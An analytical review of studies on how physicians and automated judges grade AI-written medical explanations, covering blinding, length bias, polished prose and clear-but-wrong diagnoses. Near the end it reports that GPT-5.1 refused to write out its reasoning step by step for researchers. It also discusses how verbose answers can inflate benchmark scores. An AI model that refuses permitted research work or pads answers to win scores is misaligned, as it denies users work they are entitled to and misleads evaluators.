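Buckley and colleagues designed their AI system, Dr. CaBot, to write like the experts in the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s case conferences. In these conferences, an expert who has seen only the initial case presentation explains how they would work towards a diagnosis. CaBot does the same task using OpenAI's o3 model.

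For each new case, CaBot searches more than 6,000 earlier conferences for the two most similar presentations, by default from within two years of the new case. It gives o3 the experts' discussions of those two cases, with instructions to reproduce their style. To match the format of the published discussions, the prompts discourage bullet points and rule out introductions and sections headed "Synthesis" or "Conclusion". CaBot can also query a database of medical abstracts up to 25 times to find citations. The team kept revising the system in response to physicians' feedback to make it resemble an expert more closely, and had it say "uh" and "um" in a video version.

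Five internists (two attendings and three residents) compared CaBot's discussions with the published ones for 27 cases from 2023 to 2025. They correctly identified the source in 16 of 62 trials, compared with about 31 expected from random guessing.

The 62 trials consisted of 31 pairs of texts. An internist who attributes one text in a pair to the AI also attributes the other to the expert, so both answers are right or both are wrong. The internists judged eight pairs correctly and 22 incorrectly, and were unsure about one, which is counted as wrong in the published figure. Chance would produce a result this lopsided about twice in 10,000 attempts if all 62 answers were independent, but about once in 100 with 31 pairs. The 95% confidence interval for accuracy also widens, from the published 17–38% to about 14–43%.

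The 31 pairs aren't fully independent, because some cases came up more than once and the same five people made all the choices. One person with a mistaken idea of what AI writing looks like could easily get many pairs wrong.

*AI-Generated Exposure Hierarchies for Body Dysmorphic Disorder* (2026) shows how much one rater can affect a study's result. Three raters each saw 18 pairs of treatment plans for the disorder, which is a distressing preoccupation with perceived flaws in one's appearance. Each pair had one plan by GPT-5 and one by an expert. The raters picked out the AI's plan in 17 of 54 comparisons (31.5%), which the study reports as significantly below chance. But one rater got ten right, another six and the third only one. Without the third rater, the total would have been 16 out of 36, which is well within the range expected by chance.

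The third rater was also the best of the three at telling the plans apart, despite labelling 17 of the 18 pairs wrongly. Guessing would get about nine pairs right, so a rater who gets 17 wrong has almost certainly noticed a real difference between the texts and attached the wrong label to it. A report on a chiropractic trial, *Between-group differences in resting-state functional connectivity within the brain's extended triple-network* (2026), describes an index of −1 as "complete blinding", or as unblinding in the opposite direction. Only the second description makes sense for a forced choice between two texts.

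CaBot's index of −0.45 therefore supports a narrower conclusion than that of Buckley and colleagues, who write that physicians struggle to distinguish CaBot's discussions from those of experts. The internists took CaBot's text for the human one in about seven pairs out of ten, which is good evidence that CaBot can pass for an expert, but not that the two kinds of text looked the same. CaBot's text was also a deliberate imitation, and o3 writing in its usual style might have been much easier to spot.

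The internists' comments suggest that they may have misjudged who wrote an explanation by assuming that the worse text was the AI's. One internist called an expert's published discussion "crazy verbose and really hard to follow" and would have been shocked to learn that a physician wrote it.

For 22 of the cases, internists rated both discussions from 1 to 5 on overall quality, diagnostic justification, citation quality and learner engagement. CaBot's discussions got higher ratings on all four. Buckley and colleagues show the ratings in a chart but don't state the averages in their text, so the size of the lead is hard to judge.

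The matched style makes this a fairer comparison than one between an expert's essay and a model's bullet points. But the team had revised CaBot's writing in response to physicians' comments, and the experts had no such feedback. The model may also have been trained on some of the published discussions, because o3's training data ran to the end of May 2024 and the cases began in 2023. Buckley and colleagues found similar performance on newer cases in their wider tests, which makes memorisation less of a worry.

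### What gives the author away

Dennstädt and colleagues used 50 questions from the daily work of radiation oncologists at European hospitals. Three senior specialists and Llama3-OpenBioLLM-70B, an open model adapted for medicine, each answered every question. The physician who had submitted the question then rated the four answers, shown in random order, and guessed whether a human or an AI had written each one.

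Length was one clue. The prompt told the model to be very brief, but its median answer was still 35.5 words long, compared with 16.7 for the specialists. The longer a specialist's answer was, the less likely physicians were to recognise it as human. (The paper gives the effect as an odds ratio of −0.07. Odds ratios can't be negative, so this is presumably a coefficient on a logarithmic scale.)

Physicians who suspected an AI were still often wrong. They attributed 69 of the 200 answers to the model, but specialists had written 33 of those, so only 52% of these attributions were correct. Picking answers at random would have been right 25% of the time.

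In *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (2025), a study of advice about medicines, one evaluator identified 69 of the chatbot's 70 answers, and two others identified all 70. The chatbot's median answer was 186 words long, compared with 77 for physicians. Length can't fully explain the evaluators' accuracy, because physicians' answers ran from 13 to 378 words and the chatbot's from 46 to 441, a wide overlap. The evaluators probably also noticed tone or layout.

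Readers of scientific abstracts have reported vaguer clues to AI authorship. *Confidence without consensus?* (2026), a study of urology abstracts, reviews earlier work in which reviewers spotted ChatGPT's abstracts fairly well, mostly from an impression of vagueness and formulaic phrasing. Later studies found anything from intermediate accuracy to near-total failure, and a recent one in otolaryngology found 44.7% accuracy. These clues may not last long, because newer models may write differently and a prompt like CaBot's can suppress many of them.

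AI-written text may contain many clues that physicians miss. In *The detectability paradox* (2026), medical experts tried to distinguish human medical reports from ones written by open-weight models in English and French. They were right about 60% of the time, slightly better than chance, while a machine-learning classifier was right 97% to 98% of the time. Those clues could in principle affect a grader's impression of a report even if the grader couldn't tell whether an AI wrote it.

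In *Assessment of Large Language Model Performance* (2025), graders of medical-school essay answers correctly identified 27 of 48 student answers and 9 of 20 Microsoft Copilot answers. The indices are 0.13 and −0.10, about what guessing would produce. General-purpose detection software may not help much, since one grader tried AI detection tools and had little success.

Graders may not know when their guesses are reliable. In the body dysmorphic disorder study, the raters' confidence averaged 56 on a scale of 0 to 100 and was no higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The rater who got one of 18 pairs right had the same average confidence as the one who got six.

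### From guesses to scores

A grader's guess matters if it changes the score. Suppose that a text gets *b* more points when the grader believes that a physician wrote it than when the grader believes that an AI did. Suppose also that a grader who can't tell gives a score halfway between. Relative to that midpoint, physicians' texts gain *b*/2 times their blinding index, because right guesses help them and wrong guesses hurt them. AI texts lose *b*/2 times theirs. The resulting bias is:

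*advantage to physicians = b × the average of the two blinding indices*

In the radiation oncology study, the average index is 0.50, so a modest preference of half a point for human authors would give the specialists a 0.25-point advantage. That could account for their entire lead in quality (3.63 against 3.38 out of 5), which was not statistically significant. Dennstädt and colleagues themselves suggest that recognising the author may have unconsciously influenced the ratings.

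In the CaBot study, where the index was −0.45, the same preference would have given the AI an advantage of about 0.23 points, because the internists usually thought that its text was the expert's. If graders instead preferred texts they believed an AI had written, both biases would reverse. For the emergency lists, a half-point preference would bias Grader A's scores by at most about 0.07 points and Grader B's by almost nothing, assuming that each grader recognised the models and the physicians about equally well.

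These figures only show how large the bias could be, since none of the three studies measured *b*. Comparing the scores of texts that graders thought were human with those of texts they thought were AI wouldn't measure it either, because the score can also influence the guess. Physicians in the radiation oncology study rated an answer's quality and possible harm before guessing its author, so someone who had just rated an answer as poor might have attributed it to the AI for that reason. *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model Counseling for Continuous Glucose Monitoring in Diabetes* (2026) recorded who raters thought the author was with every set of quality ratings. Such data can show whether guesses and scores are correlated, but researchers have to assign author labels at random to find out whether the belief changes the score.

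## Do longer explanations get higher scores?

Length sometimes helped physicians to recognise AI answers, and it may also affect scores directly. Longer answers score higher in most of the available data. It is hard to tell how much of the difference they deserve, because longer explanations often contain more correct medical information.

A writer could lengthen the terse chest-pain explanation (aortic dissection, two findings and a plan for a CT angiogram) in three ways. The first is to add *content*, such as the patient's long-standing high blood pressure, which makes a dissection more likely and ought to raise the score. The second is to add *coverage* by listing six more diagnoses and a dozen tests, which raises the score on an additive rubric even if the writer doesn't know which entries matter. The third is to add a few sentences about the value of a systematic approach to chest pain.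 These contain no information about the patient, but they might raise the score through *impression*, if a grader takes them as a sign of effort or expertise.

How much an explanation can gain by covering more depends on the scale. The gain is small on R-IDEA, where the polished but wrong chest-pain explanation could earn full marks in under 70 words. On a rubric with dozens of items, an explanation can keep earning points well beyond that length by covering more of them.

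### The management trial

The best measurement comes from *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, the randomised trial that supplied the Grey Matters cases. Between November 2023 and April 2024, 92 physicians each had an hour to work through up to five cases. All could use their usual resources, and half could also use GPT-4. Blinded graders scored 400 completed cases, 375 by physicians and 25 by GPT-4 alone (five attempts at each case).

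Physicians with GPT-4 averaged 43.0% and those without it 35.7%. After adjusting for differences between cases and between physicians, the researchers estimated the gap at 6.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2). In an analysis they had not planned, they also adjusted for the number of characters in each response. Responses scored about 0.3 points higher for each additional 100 characters, and the gap shrank to 3.7 points (0.7 to 6.7).

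The article's main text doesn't give the average length of each group's responses, but the published figures allow a rough estimate. In a linear model:

*fall in the gap = points per character × difference in average length*

Adjusting for length reduced the gap by 2.8 points, so physicians with GPT-4 probably wrote about 900 more characters per case, or roughly 150 words. This method can be checked against time, because the article reports all the figures. Physicians with GPT-4 spent about two minutes longer on each case, and each extra minute was associated with 0.6 more points. Adjusting for time should therefore reduce the gap by about 1.2 points, and the actual reduction was 1.1, to 5.4.

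The trial scored management decisions, meaning those about tests, treatment and next steps, rather than diagnostic explanations. A minority of the questions asked for a diagnostic decision, and GPT-4 helped more on those, raising scores by 12.1 points. But the researchers adjusted only the total score for length, so the figure of 0.3 points per 100 characters may not hold for diagnostic explanations.

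### Why the adjustment can correct too much

If the extra text had any value, the real benefit of GPT-4 is larger than 3.7 points, because some of the other 2.8 points came from useful content rather than wordiness.

Suppose every correct step takes 100 characters to write and earns one point. Physicians with GPT-4 think of ten correct steps and those without it think of eight, so the first group scores two points higher. Because length predicts the score perfectly, adjusting for length reduces this gap to zero. But the first group's answers are longer only because they contain two more correct steps, so the adjustment removes the benefit that the trial set out to measure.

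Adjusting for length also means comparing physicians who used GPT-4 with physicians who wrote just as much without it. Those who wrote unusually long responses without it may have been more knowledgeable or thorough than the rest of their group, which would make GPT-4's benefit look smaller than it was.

The adjustment may also have removed too little. The slope of 0.3 points per 100 characters is an average over all the responses. If GPT-4 mainly supplied lists that matched many rubric items in few words, its extra characters would have earned more than that. So 3.7 points estimates the benefit that remains between responses of equal length, and the reasoning itself may have improved by less.

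Responses written with GPT-4 scored higher in the trial, but their ratings for possible harm differed little or not at all from those of responses written without it. One blinded reviewer judged that 12.7% of responses written with GPT-4 had a medium or high likelihood of causing harm, compared with 14.3% of those written without it. The share that could lead to severe harm was 7.7% and 7.5% respectively. A higher score without a matching gain in safety is plausible under an additive rubric. The article describes a higher score as a sign of "a more comprehensive answer" and sets no threshold for good care.

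### The warning about o1-preview

In the first preprint of the o1-preview study, from December 2024, Brodeur and colleagues listed the model's verbosity as their first limitation and said it could have raised its scores. They added that verbosity had not been the main factor in the original studies with GPT-4. That is fair for the management trial, where adjusting for length removed 43% of the gap. The limitations in later versions of the paper, including the one in *Science*, do not include this warning.

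On the Grey Matters cases in the preprint, o1-preview scored 49.0 percentage points higher than physicians with conventional resources and 41.6 points higher than GPT-4.

In 2026, allenlimd took up the issue in an eLetter, an online comment that *Science* attaches to an article. allenlimd mainly criticizes the headline comparison in the published version, 89% for o1-preview against 34% for physicians. One Grey Matters question asks how to investigate a patient's involuntary weight loss. Its rubric has 22 items worth 19 points in total and no penalty for excessive or wrong tests. A CT scan of the abdomen and pelvis earns one point, the same as asking whether the patient can afford food. allenlimd argues that a model that lists everything would collect most of the points, while a focused physician could not match as many items even with sharper reasoning. allenlimd notes one exception, a question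 about antibiotics that gives zero points for clinically wrong choices.

As an example of what graders will tolerate, allenlimd cites a test plan that o1-preview wrote for one of the published case conferences. The patient had Crohn disease, an inflammation of the bowel. The plan contained more than 30 tests in eight categories, including a bone marrow biopsy, four specialist consultations and tests for two uncommon infections. The graders still rated it 1 out of 2, or "helpful".

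### Does the listing argument hold?

The example is weak evidence that longer explanations get higher scores. It comes from a different experiment, which used a simple scale of 0 to 2 and no additive rubric. The long list's score of 1 was also poor by the model's standards, since 87.5% of its plans got a 2, 11% got a 1 and 1.5% got a 0, according to the preprint. The example shows that a plan full of needless and invasive tests can avoid the bottom score, but not that the extra tests raised the score.

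Grey Matters caps the points for each question to discourage exhaustive answers, but a cap of 19 points on a list of 22 items does little to discourage them. If most items are worth one point, a writer can keep gaining points by listing more until about 19 match. A physician who orders only the six most useful tests would get about six points.

GPT-4's score is the best evidence against the idea that an AI model can earn most of the points just by writing at length. On the same cases, with the same prompt that o1-preview later received, GPT-4 averaged only 43.7%, about the same as physicians who used it. Its 7.3-point lead over physicians without it was not statistically significant (confidence interval −0.7 to 15.4). But Brodeur and colleagues did not compare the lengths of the answers, so GPT-4's may have been far shorter than o1-preview's. Different people also graded the two models.

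In the trial, scores were 0.3 points higher for each additional 100 characters. At that rate, o1-preview's responses would have had to be about 16,000 characters (roughly 2,500 words) longer per case than the physicians' for length to explain its 49-point lead. A model can write that much, but it would be a very long answer to a few questions. The rate also mostly describes physicians' responses, so it may not hold for responses so much longer than theirs.

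Character count may also be the wrong measure, because the rubric score depends on the number of distinct correct items, which is only loosely related to length. "CBC, TSH, HIV, CXR" names four tests in 18 characters and could earn four points, while a sentence explaining why one of them matters might take 100 characters and earn one. The physicians could therefore have raised their scores a lot by listing more items, without writing much more.

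allenlimd also sees a pattern across the six experiments, with the model's lead largest where the scoring rewards listing and small or absent where it demands focused judgement. Several of the experiments don't fit. The letter counts the "cannot-miss" diagnoses as a test of focused judgement, but the score there was the share of dangerous conditions that appeared anywhere in the differential, so a longer list could only help. The model still had no significant lead. The letter puts the Landmark cases in the same group, although their 19-point rubric is additive too and the model's six answers are too few to settle the size of its lead.

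The emergency-department experiment is a better test because the researchers cut every list to five diagnoses. The model still did better than both attendings at first assessment. At admission, when more information was available, it was right in 81.6% of cases, compared with 78.9% and 69.7% for the attendings. allenlimd says the shrinking lead further supports the listing argument, but differences in length are very unlikely to have caused the lead to shrink unless the attendings often listed fewer than five conditions. The simpler explanation is that everyone does better with more information, which leaves less room for a lead.

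The letter's remaining objection, that most of the comparison scores came from earlier studies, is sound. (Its summary goes too far in adding that the physicians had worked on different cases, since the Grey Matters, Landmark and NEJM Healer cases were the same for both.)

o1-preview probably led on the Grey Matters cases partly because its answers covered more of the possible steps. Its lead is still evidence of considerable knowledge, because the model had to name most of the steps that panels of five experts thought reasonable. The score is much weaker evidence of whether it could have chosen the few steps each patient needed.

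### Scores with a correction for length

Developers of medical benchmarks have started to correct for length routinely. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each HealthBench criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, so harmful or false statements reduce the score. Longer answers still gain because they have more opportunities to satisfy the positive criteria, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026). It adds that a developer could exploit this to raise a score without making the answers more useful or safer.

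OpenAI measured the effect by running several of its models at different verbosity settings. It now applies this correction:

*adjusted score = raw score − c × (length in characters − 2,000)*

An answer of 2,000 characters keeps its score, while longer answers lose points and shorter ones gain them. The constant *c* is higher for HealthBench Hard, a set of difficult questions, than for HealthBench Professional, which covers questions from clinicians.

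Correcting for length can change which model ranks first. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives uncorrected and corrected scores for two models larger than its own. On HealthBench Professional, Claude Opus 5 scored 67.9 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 62.4 before the correction; afterwards, they scored 57.8 and 59.1. The correction formula implies that Claude's answers averaged about 5,500 characters and GPT's about 3,100. On HealthBench Hard, the two models were nearly tied before the correction (38.3 and 38.6), but GPT-5.6 Sol led by nine points afterwards.

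Correcting scores for length can also leave a ranking almost unchanged. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, tested ten models on Chinese-language cases, using criteria that physicians had written. They asked two of the models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max, for concise, ordinary and detailed answers to the same 406 cases. The median detailed answer was more than three times as long as the median concise one, and scores rose by 5.8 points per 1,000 characters. When they used that rate to adjust all ten models' scores for length, the ranking on cases built from real laboratory reports didn't change. On the simpler written scenarios, Kimi-K3 replaced Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro in second place.

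Expressed in the same units, the published slopes are of similar size, with one exception.

| Evaluation | Why lengths differed | Points per 100 characters, on a scale of 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Management trial | Physicians' own writing, half of them with GPT-4 | 0.3 |
| HealthBench Professional | Verbosity settings | 0.29 |
| HealthBench | Verbosity settings | 0.60 |
| HealthBench Hard | Verbosity settings | 0.78 |
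| HealthBench Consensus | Verbosity settings | 0.04 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Prompts for concise or detailed answers | 0.58 |

The first two rows match by coincidence, since the tasks, writers and graders were all different. Zhao and colleagues counted Chinese characters, which each carry more meaning than a letter. The slope for HealthBench Consensus is tiny, probably because models already score about 95 out of 100, so longer answers can't raise the score much.

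In the benchmark experiments, the same model wrote both the short and the long answers, so greater knowledge can't explain the difference in scores, though it could in the management trial. The slopes still reflect added content as well as length, because a model asked for more detail includes things it had left out, and some of them are worth reading. Zhao and colleagues make this point about their own figure. Software did most of the grading, using physicians' criteria, so the slopes are weak evidence of whether length impresses human readers.

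A straight-line correction for length gives odd results at the extremes. On HealthBench Hard, a blank answer that scored zero before the correction would get about 16 points just for being short, compared with an adjusted score of 20.2 for GPT-5.3 Instant.

Some length is necessary, at least for answers to clinicians' questions. *MDIA* (2026), which describes a diagnostic system of the same name, groups the system's 525 HealthBench Professional answers by length. The average score was 0.47 for answers under 2,000 characters, 0.68 for those between 2,000 and 3,000, and 0.71 for those between 4,000 and 5,000. The shortest answers scored lowest because they left out items that the rubric gave points for. The developers then told the system to cut introductions and filler but never drug doses, warning signs or possible diagnoses. The average answer shrank by more than a third, from 4,383 to 2,789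 characters, and the score improved.

### When clinicians choose between two answers

A rubric, by design, gives higher scores to answers that cover more of its criteria. Without one, clinicians can choose whichever answer they find more useful. In *MedArena*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a website where clinicians type in a question, see anonymous answers from two AI models and pick the better one. By November 2025, 357 clinicians had recorded 1,571 preferences among 12 models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. About a fifth of the questions concerned clinical cases and diagnosis.

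The preferred answers were longer, with a median of 4,386 characters compared with 3,804 for the others, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Wu and colleagues then fitted a statistical model that predicted each choice from which two AI models had answered and from five features of style: length, headings, lists, bold text and citations. Length no longer had a significant effect (coefficient 0.118, 95% confidence interval −0.073 to 0.322). Bold text had a much larger positive coefficient (0.631), while the coefficient for lists was negative (−0.399). Adjusting for style hardly changed the AI models' ratings, and the adjusted and unadjusted ratings had a correlation of 0.96.

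Wu and colleagues conclude that length doesn't meaningfully contribute to clinicians' view of quality, but their data support a weaker claim. If the coefficient is a log odds, as is usual in such models, the interval runs from a 7% fall to a 38% rise in the odds of winning for each standard deviation of extra length, which is consistent with a modest preference for longer answers. Long answers also tend to contain more headings and bold text, which makes it hard to separate the effects of these features.

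The reasons clinicians gave in 153 cases suggest that they chose answers for their content, or at least for how substantial they seemed. About a third of the explanations cited depth and detail, and about a fifth cited accuracy. More detailed answers are usually longer, so a preference for detail will look like a preference for length. Nobody checked whether the additional detail was correct, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians could have favoured answers that were persuasive but wrong.

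### Scoring one sentence at a time

If an answer's overall impression raises its scores, it should matter less when graders rate one sentence at a time. *CQA-EVAL* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared ratings of whole answers with ratings of single sentences. It used 100 questions that patients had asked on a health app, with three answers to each, from physicians, GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 3.1. Six physicians rated whole answers in one condition. In the other, they saw the full answer but rated only one highlighted sentence at a time, up to six per answer.

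| Answers by | Average length in tokens | Correctness, whole answer | Correctness, by sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 106 | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | 124 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Llama 3.1 | 170 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

The physicians' answers went from clearly the worst to level with the best. Bologna and colleagues suggest that the graders had mistaken length for information, or liked how the models presented it. They also suggest that rating single sentences helped the graders separate correctness from elaboration.

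Length alone doesn't explain these ratings very well. Llama's answers were 37% longer than GPT-4's but got almost the same correctness rating when graders saw the full answers. GPT-4's answers were only 17% longer than the physicians' but got far higher ratings. Other features of the models' answers, such as their tone or organisation, may have mattered more.

The physicians' gain may also be partly due to sentence ratings leaving out omissions, which helps short answers. A grader who rates a whole answer may mark it down for missing something, while a grader who rates one sentence has no reason to. Bologna and colleagues told graders to judge correctness by agreement with current medical knowledge, so omissions shouldn't have counted, but people don't always keep such criteria separate. On relevance, the physicians' answers ranked last under both methods, at 0.70 for whole answers and 0.64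 by sentence.

When graders rated individual sentences instead of whole answers, their agreement rose from 0.74 to about 0.90 for correctness but fell from 0.71 to about 0.3 for relevance, measured with a version of kappa that stays high when nearly all the ratings are the same. Rating sentences took 460 seconds per answer, compared with 239 for whole answers, although rating three sentences per answer gave much the same results as rating six. For a diagnostic explanation, this kind of grading could help to catch a false finding, such as the claim that the two arm pressures were symmetrical. It would help less with a missing finding, and it could overlook a conclusion that doesn't follow from a series of true sentences.

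### When more reasoning goes with more errors

In one small study, longer reasoning tended to accompany wrong answers, contrary to what graders assume when they take length as a sign of expertise. *Medical Reasoning in LLMs* (Moëll, Sand Aronsson and Akbar, 2025) tested the model DeepSeek R1 on 100 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. It got 93 right. The reasoning it wrote before answering averaged 3,648 characters for right answers and 8,118 for wrong ones (p = 0.032).

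Moëll and colleagues suggest treating length as a measure of uncertainty and propose a threshold of 5,000 characters, below which an answer is likely to be right. But only seven answers were wrong, so one or two very long ones could account for much of the difference in length between right and wrong answers. The researchers also had no second set of questions to test the threshold on. Hard questions probably lead to both longer reasoning and more mistakes.

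This text was a working record that the model produced before answering with a single letter, and no physician scored it for quality. In one of the seven errors, the model settled on the correct option in the working record but then gave a different letter as its answer. Moëll and colleagues therefore don't show that shorter diagnostic explanations are more often right. Researchers would need to have a model answer the same question many times, and compare its longer attempts with its shorter ones, to find out whether length signals error when difficulty is held constant.

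## Does polished prose hide wrong reasoning from physician graders?

The polished chest-pain explanation names the wrong disease and claims that the blood pressures in the patient's arms match, when they differ by 34 points. Good prose could raise a grader's score despite these errors in two ways. The first is through *processing fluency*, or how easily the mind takes something in. People can mistake that ease for a sign that a statement is true, so a grader might miss the false claim about the arm pressures. The second is through the *halo effect*, in which a good impression of one quality raises a person's ratings of others. A grader who admired the tidy summary might notice the false claim and still score the rest of the argument generously.

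### The Dr. Fox lecture

The best-known demonstration is a lecture experiment that Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly published in 1973. They had a distinguished-looking actor give a talk on a subject he knew nothing about, titled "Mathematical Game Theory as Applied to Physician Education". They called him Dr. Myron L. Fox and gave him an impressive false biography. Armstrong (1980) describes an hour of double talk, false logic, contradictions and irrelevant humour, followed by half an hour of discussion. The 55 listeners, in three audiences, included psychiatrists, psychologists, social workers and educators. They found the lecture clear and stimulating, and none of them realised that it was nonsense.

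The experiment had no comparison lecture with real content, and its eight-item questionnaire asked only how satisfied the listeners were. Ware and Williams (1974), one of whom had worked on the original experiment, pointed out in *An Experimental Study of the "Doctor Fox Effect"* that nobody had tested the listeners on what they learned or asked them about it.

Ware and Williams filmed the same actor giving six lectures on the biochemistry of memory. The lectures contained 26, 14 or 4 substantive points, and he delivered each version twice, once expressively, with warmth and humour, and once flatly. Six groups of students (207 in all) each watched one lecture, rated it and took a 26-question test.

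| Points in the lecture | Rating, expressive | Rating, flat | Test score, expressive | Test score, flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 58.0 | 48.7 | 12.5 | 9.5 |
| 14 | 59.1 | 35.5 | 10.9 | 7.7 |
| 4 | 53.9 | 34.4 | 9.5 | 8.4 |

When the delivery was flat, students rated the fullest lecture much higher than the middle one. When it was expressive, the three ratings did not differ significantly. So expressive delivery raised ratings and also made them less sensitive to substance, an interaction that a simple sum of soundness and style leaves out. Williams and Ware found the same pattern in 1976 in a larger design, which Knight summarises in *The Dr. Fox Effect*. They told some students about a test before the lecture and others only afterwards.

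However, students also scored between one and three questions higher on the test after an expressive lecture. Ware and Williams could not say whether they had learned more or just tried harder. Either way, part of the higher rating may have been deserved, because a lively lecturer can be a better teacher. That doesn't justify rating a diagnostic explanation higher for its prose, because clear writing makes an argument for the wrong disease easier to follow without making the argument any better.

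Peer and Babad (2014), in *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited*, showed the original video to several new samples of students. Each sample rated the lecture highly, even when the researchers controlled for people's tendency to agree with questionnaire items and for the speaker's supposed prestige. The students enjoyed the empty lecture, but when asked directly, they did not think they had learned anything from it.

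People are easier to mislead when there is some real content. In an experiment by the psychologist Shana Carpenter and colleagues, a lecturer recorded two videos using the same script. In one she stood upright, kept eye contact and spoke without notes, and in the other she slumped and read haltingly. Students who watched the fluent version thought they had learned more than those who watched the halting one, but both groups had learned about the same amount. The experiment is closer to a grader's situation because a wrong diagnostic explanation usually contains many true statements about the patient.

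Difficult prose can also impress people. Armstrong found that readers associated harder-to-read management research with greater competence. Physicians could similarly give credit for dense clinical vocabulary, which earns a point on R-IDEA.

These experiments show that style can affect ratings, but the raters were students or other listeners judging talks. A physician with a scoring rubric and the patient's details has a different task, and Peer and Babad's result suggests that the ratings depend a lot on which question the physician is answering.

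### Clear explanations of wrong diagnoses

Ajmal M., Roy and colleagues (2026), in *CLExEval*, asked graders about clarity and correctness separately. They took 40 published reports of rare cases and made five versions of each, with less and less information:

- **Full case:** the complete report, including the name of the diagnosis.
- **Level 0:** the same report without the name.
- **Level 1:** the strongest clue is also gone.
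- **Level 2:** the two strongest clues are gone or described only vaguely.
- **Level 3:** the most abstract version, without most of the main clues.

Two models, GPT-4o-mini (a small general-purpose OpenAI model from 2024) and HuatuoGPT-o1-8B (an open model adapted for medicine), wrote out their reasoning and a final answer for each of the 200 versions. Two licensed physicians and two senior medical interns graded the 400 anonymised answers, with two people grading each one. Each grader scored seven qualities of an answer from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.25. This produced 5,600 scores and took about 1,000 hours of work. The graders agreed well, with an intraclass correlation of 0.802.

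GPT-4o-mini diagnosed 95% of the full cases correctly, which is unremarkable because the reports named the disease. Its accuracy fell to 65% at Level 0, 62.5% at Level 1, 30% at Level 2 and 32.5% at Level 3. (The paper states only the first and last of these figures. The others follow from the model's total of 86 wrong answers and the share of wrong answers at each level in which its reasoning mentioned the right diagnosis.) Removing the name alone therefore accounted for nearly half of the overall fall.

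At Level 3, GPT-4o-mini still scored 0.881 for communication, while the score for diagnostic precision was 0.453. (It is unclear from the paper whether the second figure is for GPT-4o-mini alone or for both models.) Ajmal M. and colleagues call the difference between the two scores, here 0.428, the "illusion gap".

Graders gave clear explanations of wrong diagnoses high scores for communication and low scores for precision, as they should have, so the gap between the two scores is not itself a grading error. Across all the answers, the two scores had a correlation of 0.482. A halo effect would raise this correlation, but so would any real tendency for clearer answers to be right more often.

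The graders also had the correct diagnosis for every case, which clinicians had established in advance and which most readers lack. They scored precision mostly by comparing the model's answer with that diagnosis, so the prose had little chance of misleading them about precision.

### The scores for reasoning

Qualities such as the depth of an argument have no answer key, and there GPT-4o-mini did much better than its diagnoses would suggest.

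| Quality | GPT-4o-mini | HuatuoGPT-o1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic precision | 0.713 | 0.654 | 0.059 |
| Differential reasoning | 0.876 | 0.552 | 0.324 |
| Use of evidence | 0.888 | 0.725 | 0.163 |
| Depth of justification | 0.874 | 0.719 | 0.155 |
| Communication | 0.938 | 0.777 | 0.161 |
| All seven qualities | 0.867 | 0.699 | 0.168 |

GPT-4o-mini's diagnoses were only slightly better than HuatuoGPT-o1's, but its lead in overall score was almost three times as large as its lead in diagnosis. A study that reported only the overall score would make GPT-4o-mini look far better at diagnosis than HuatuoGPT-o1.

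The prompts may explain part of this. Ajmal M. and colleagues gave both models the same instructions. For GPT-4o-mini only, they added a sample answer and told the model to act as a senior diagnostician and explain how it weighed the evidence and ruled out alternatives. They attribute GPT-4o-mini's structured style partly to its training, but they had also prompted it for several of the qualities that the graders later scored.

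GPT-4o-mini's score for depth of justification never fell below 0.50, even when its diagnosis was wrong. HuatuoGPT-o1 often received 0.25. Ajmal M. and colleagues conclude that plausible explanations can hide clinical failures, and that HuatuoGPT-o1's errors were easier to see because its reasoning was visibly incoherent.

It's hard to know how much of that credit was undeserved. If the chest-pain case left out the sudden onset, the spread to the back and the difference in blood pressure between the arms, a heart attack would be a reasonable leading diagnosis. A grader should then give a careful argument for it a decent score, even though the patient has an aortic dissection. Many of the wrong diagnoses at Levels 2 and 3 may have been defensible in this way. But if the case gives the arm pressures and the explanation misreports them, the explanation shouldn't get high marks for depth.

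The graders probably gave some undeserved credit, because both models sometimes invented specific diseases to fit the remaining clues. Ajmal M. and colleagues put the rate at 24.2% for each model where its answers had become unstable. A better test would look only at the wrong answers from Levels 0 and 1, where most or all of the clues were still present. GPT-4o-mini gave 29 of these. If they scored as high for depth as the wrong answers at Level 3, missing clues would be a poor explanation for the graders' generous scores. The researchers plan to publish all 5,600 scores, so others could run this test.

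Ratings of justification depth correlated with correctness at 0.692. This is higher than the correlation for communication, as we would expect if graders were responding to the argument as well as the prose. But graders who knew the right diagnosis could also have marked an argument down because its conclusion was wrong, which would raise the correlation even if they hadn't found the flaw in the reasoning.

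The panel was small, and half its members had not finished their medical training. Both models are weak by late-2026 standards. The team tried the newer GPT-5.1 but dropped it because it refused to write out its reasoning step by step. Stronger models may still have the same problem. In *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) stress-tested six leading models, including GPT-5, and report convincing but flawed reasoning.

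### Automated judges with the answer in hand

Many researchers now have another AI model do the grading, because physicians' time is expensive. To test this practice, Ajmal M. and colleagues collected 142 answers that the human graders had scored 0.25 or less on at least one quality. They showed four models each answer with its case, the rubric and the correct diagnosis, and counted a score of 0.75 or more as approval.

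| Judge | Failures approved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 68 of 142 | 47.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 80 of 141 | 56.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 126 of 142 | 88.7% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B | 138 of 138 | 100% |

In one case, a newborn had a blockage at the outlet of the stomach, and HuatuoGPT-o1 diagnosed a blockage further down, in the duodenum. The human graders gave the diagnosis 0, but the automated judges gave it full marks.

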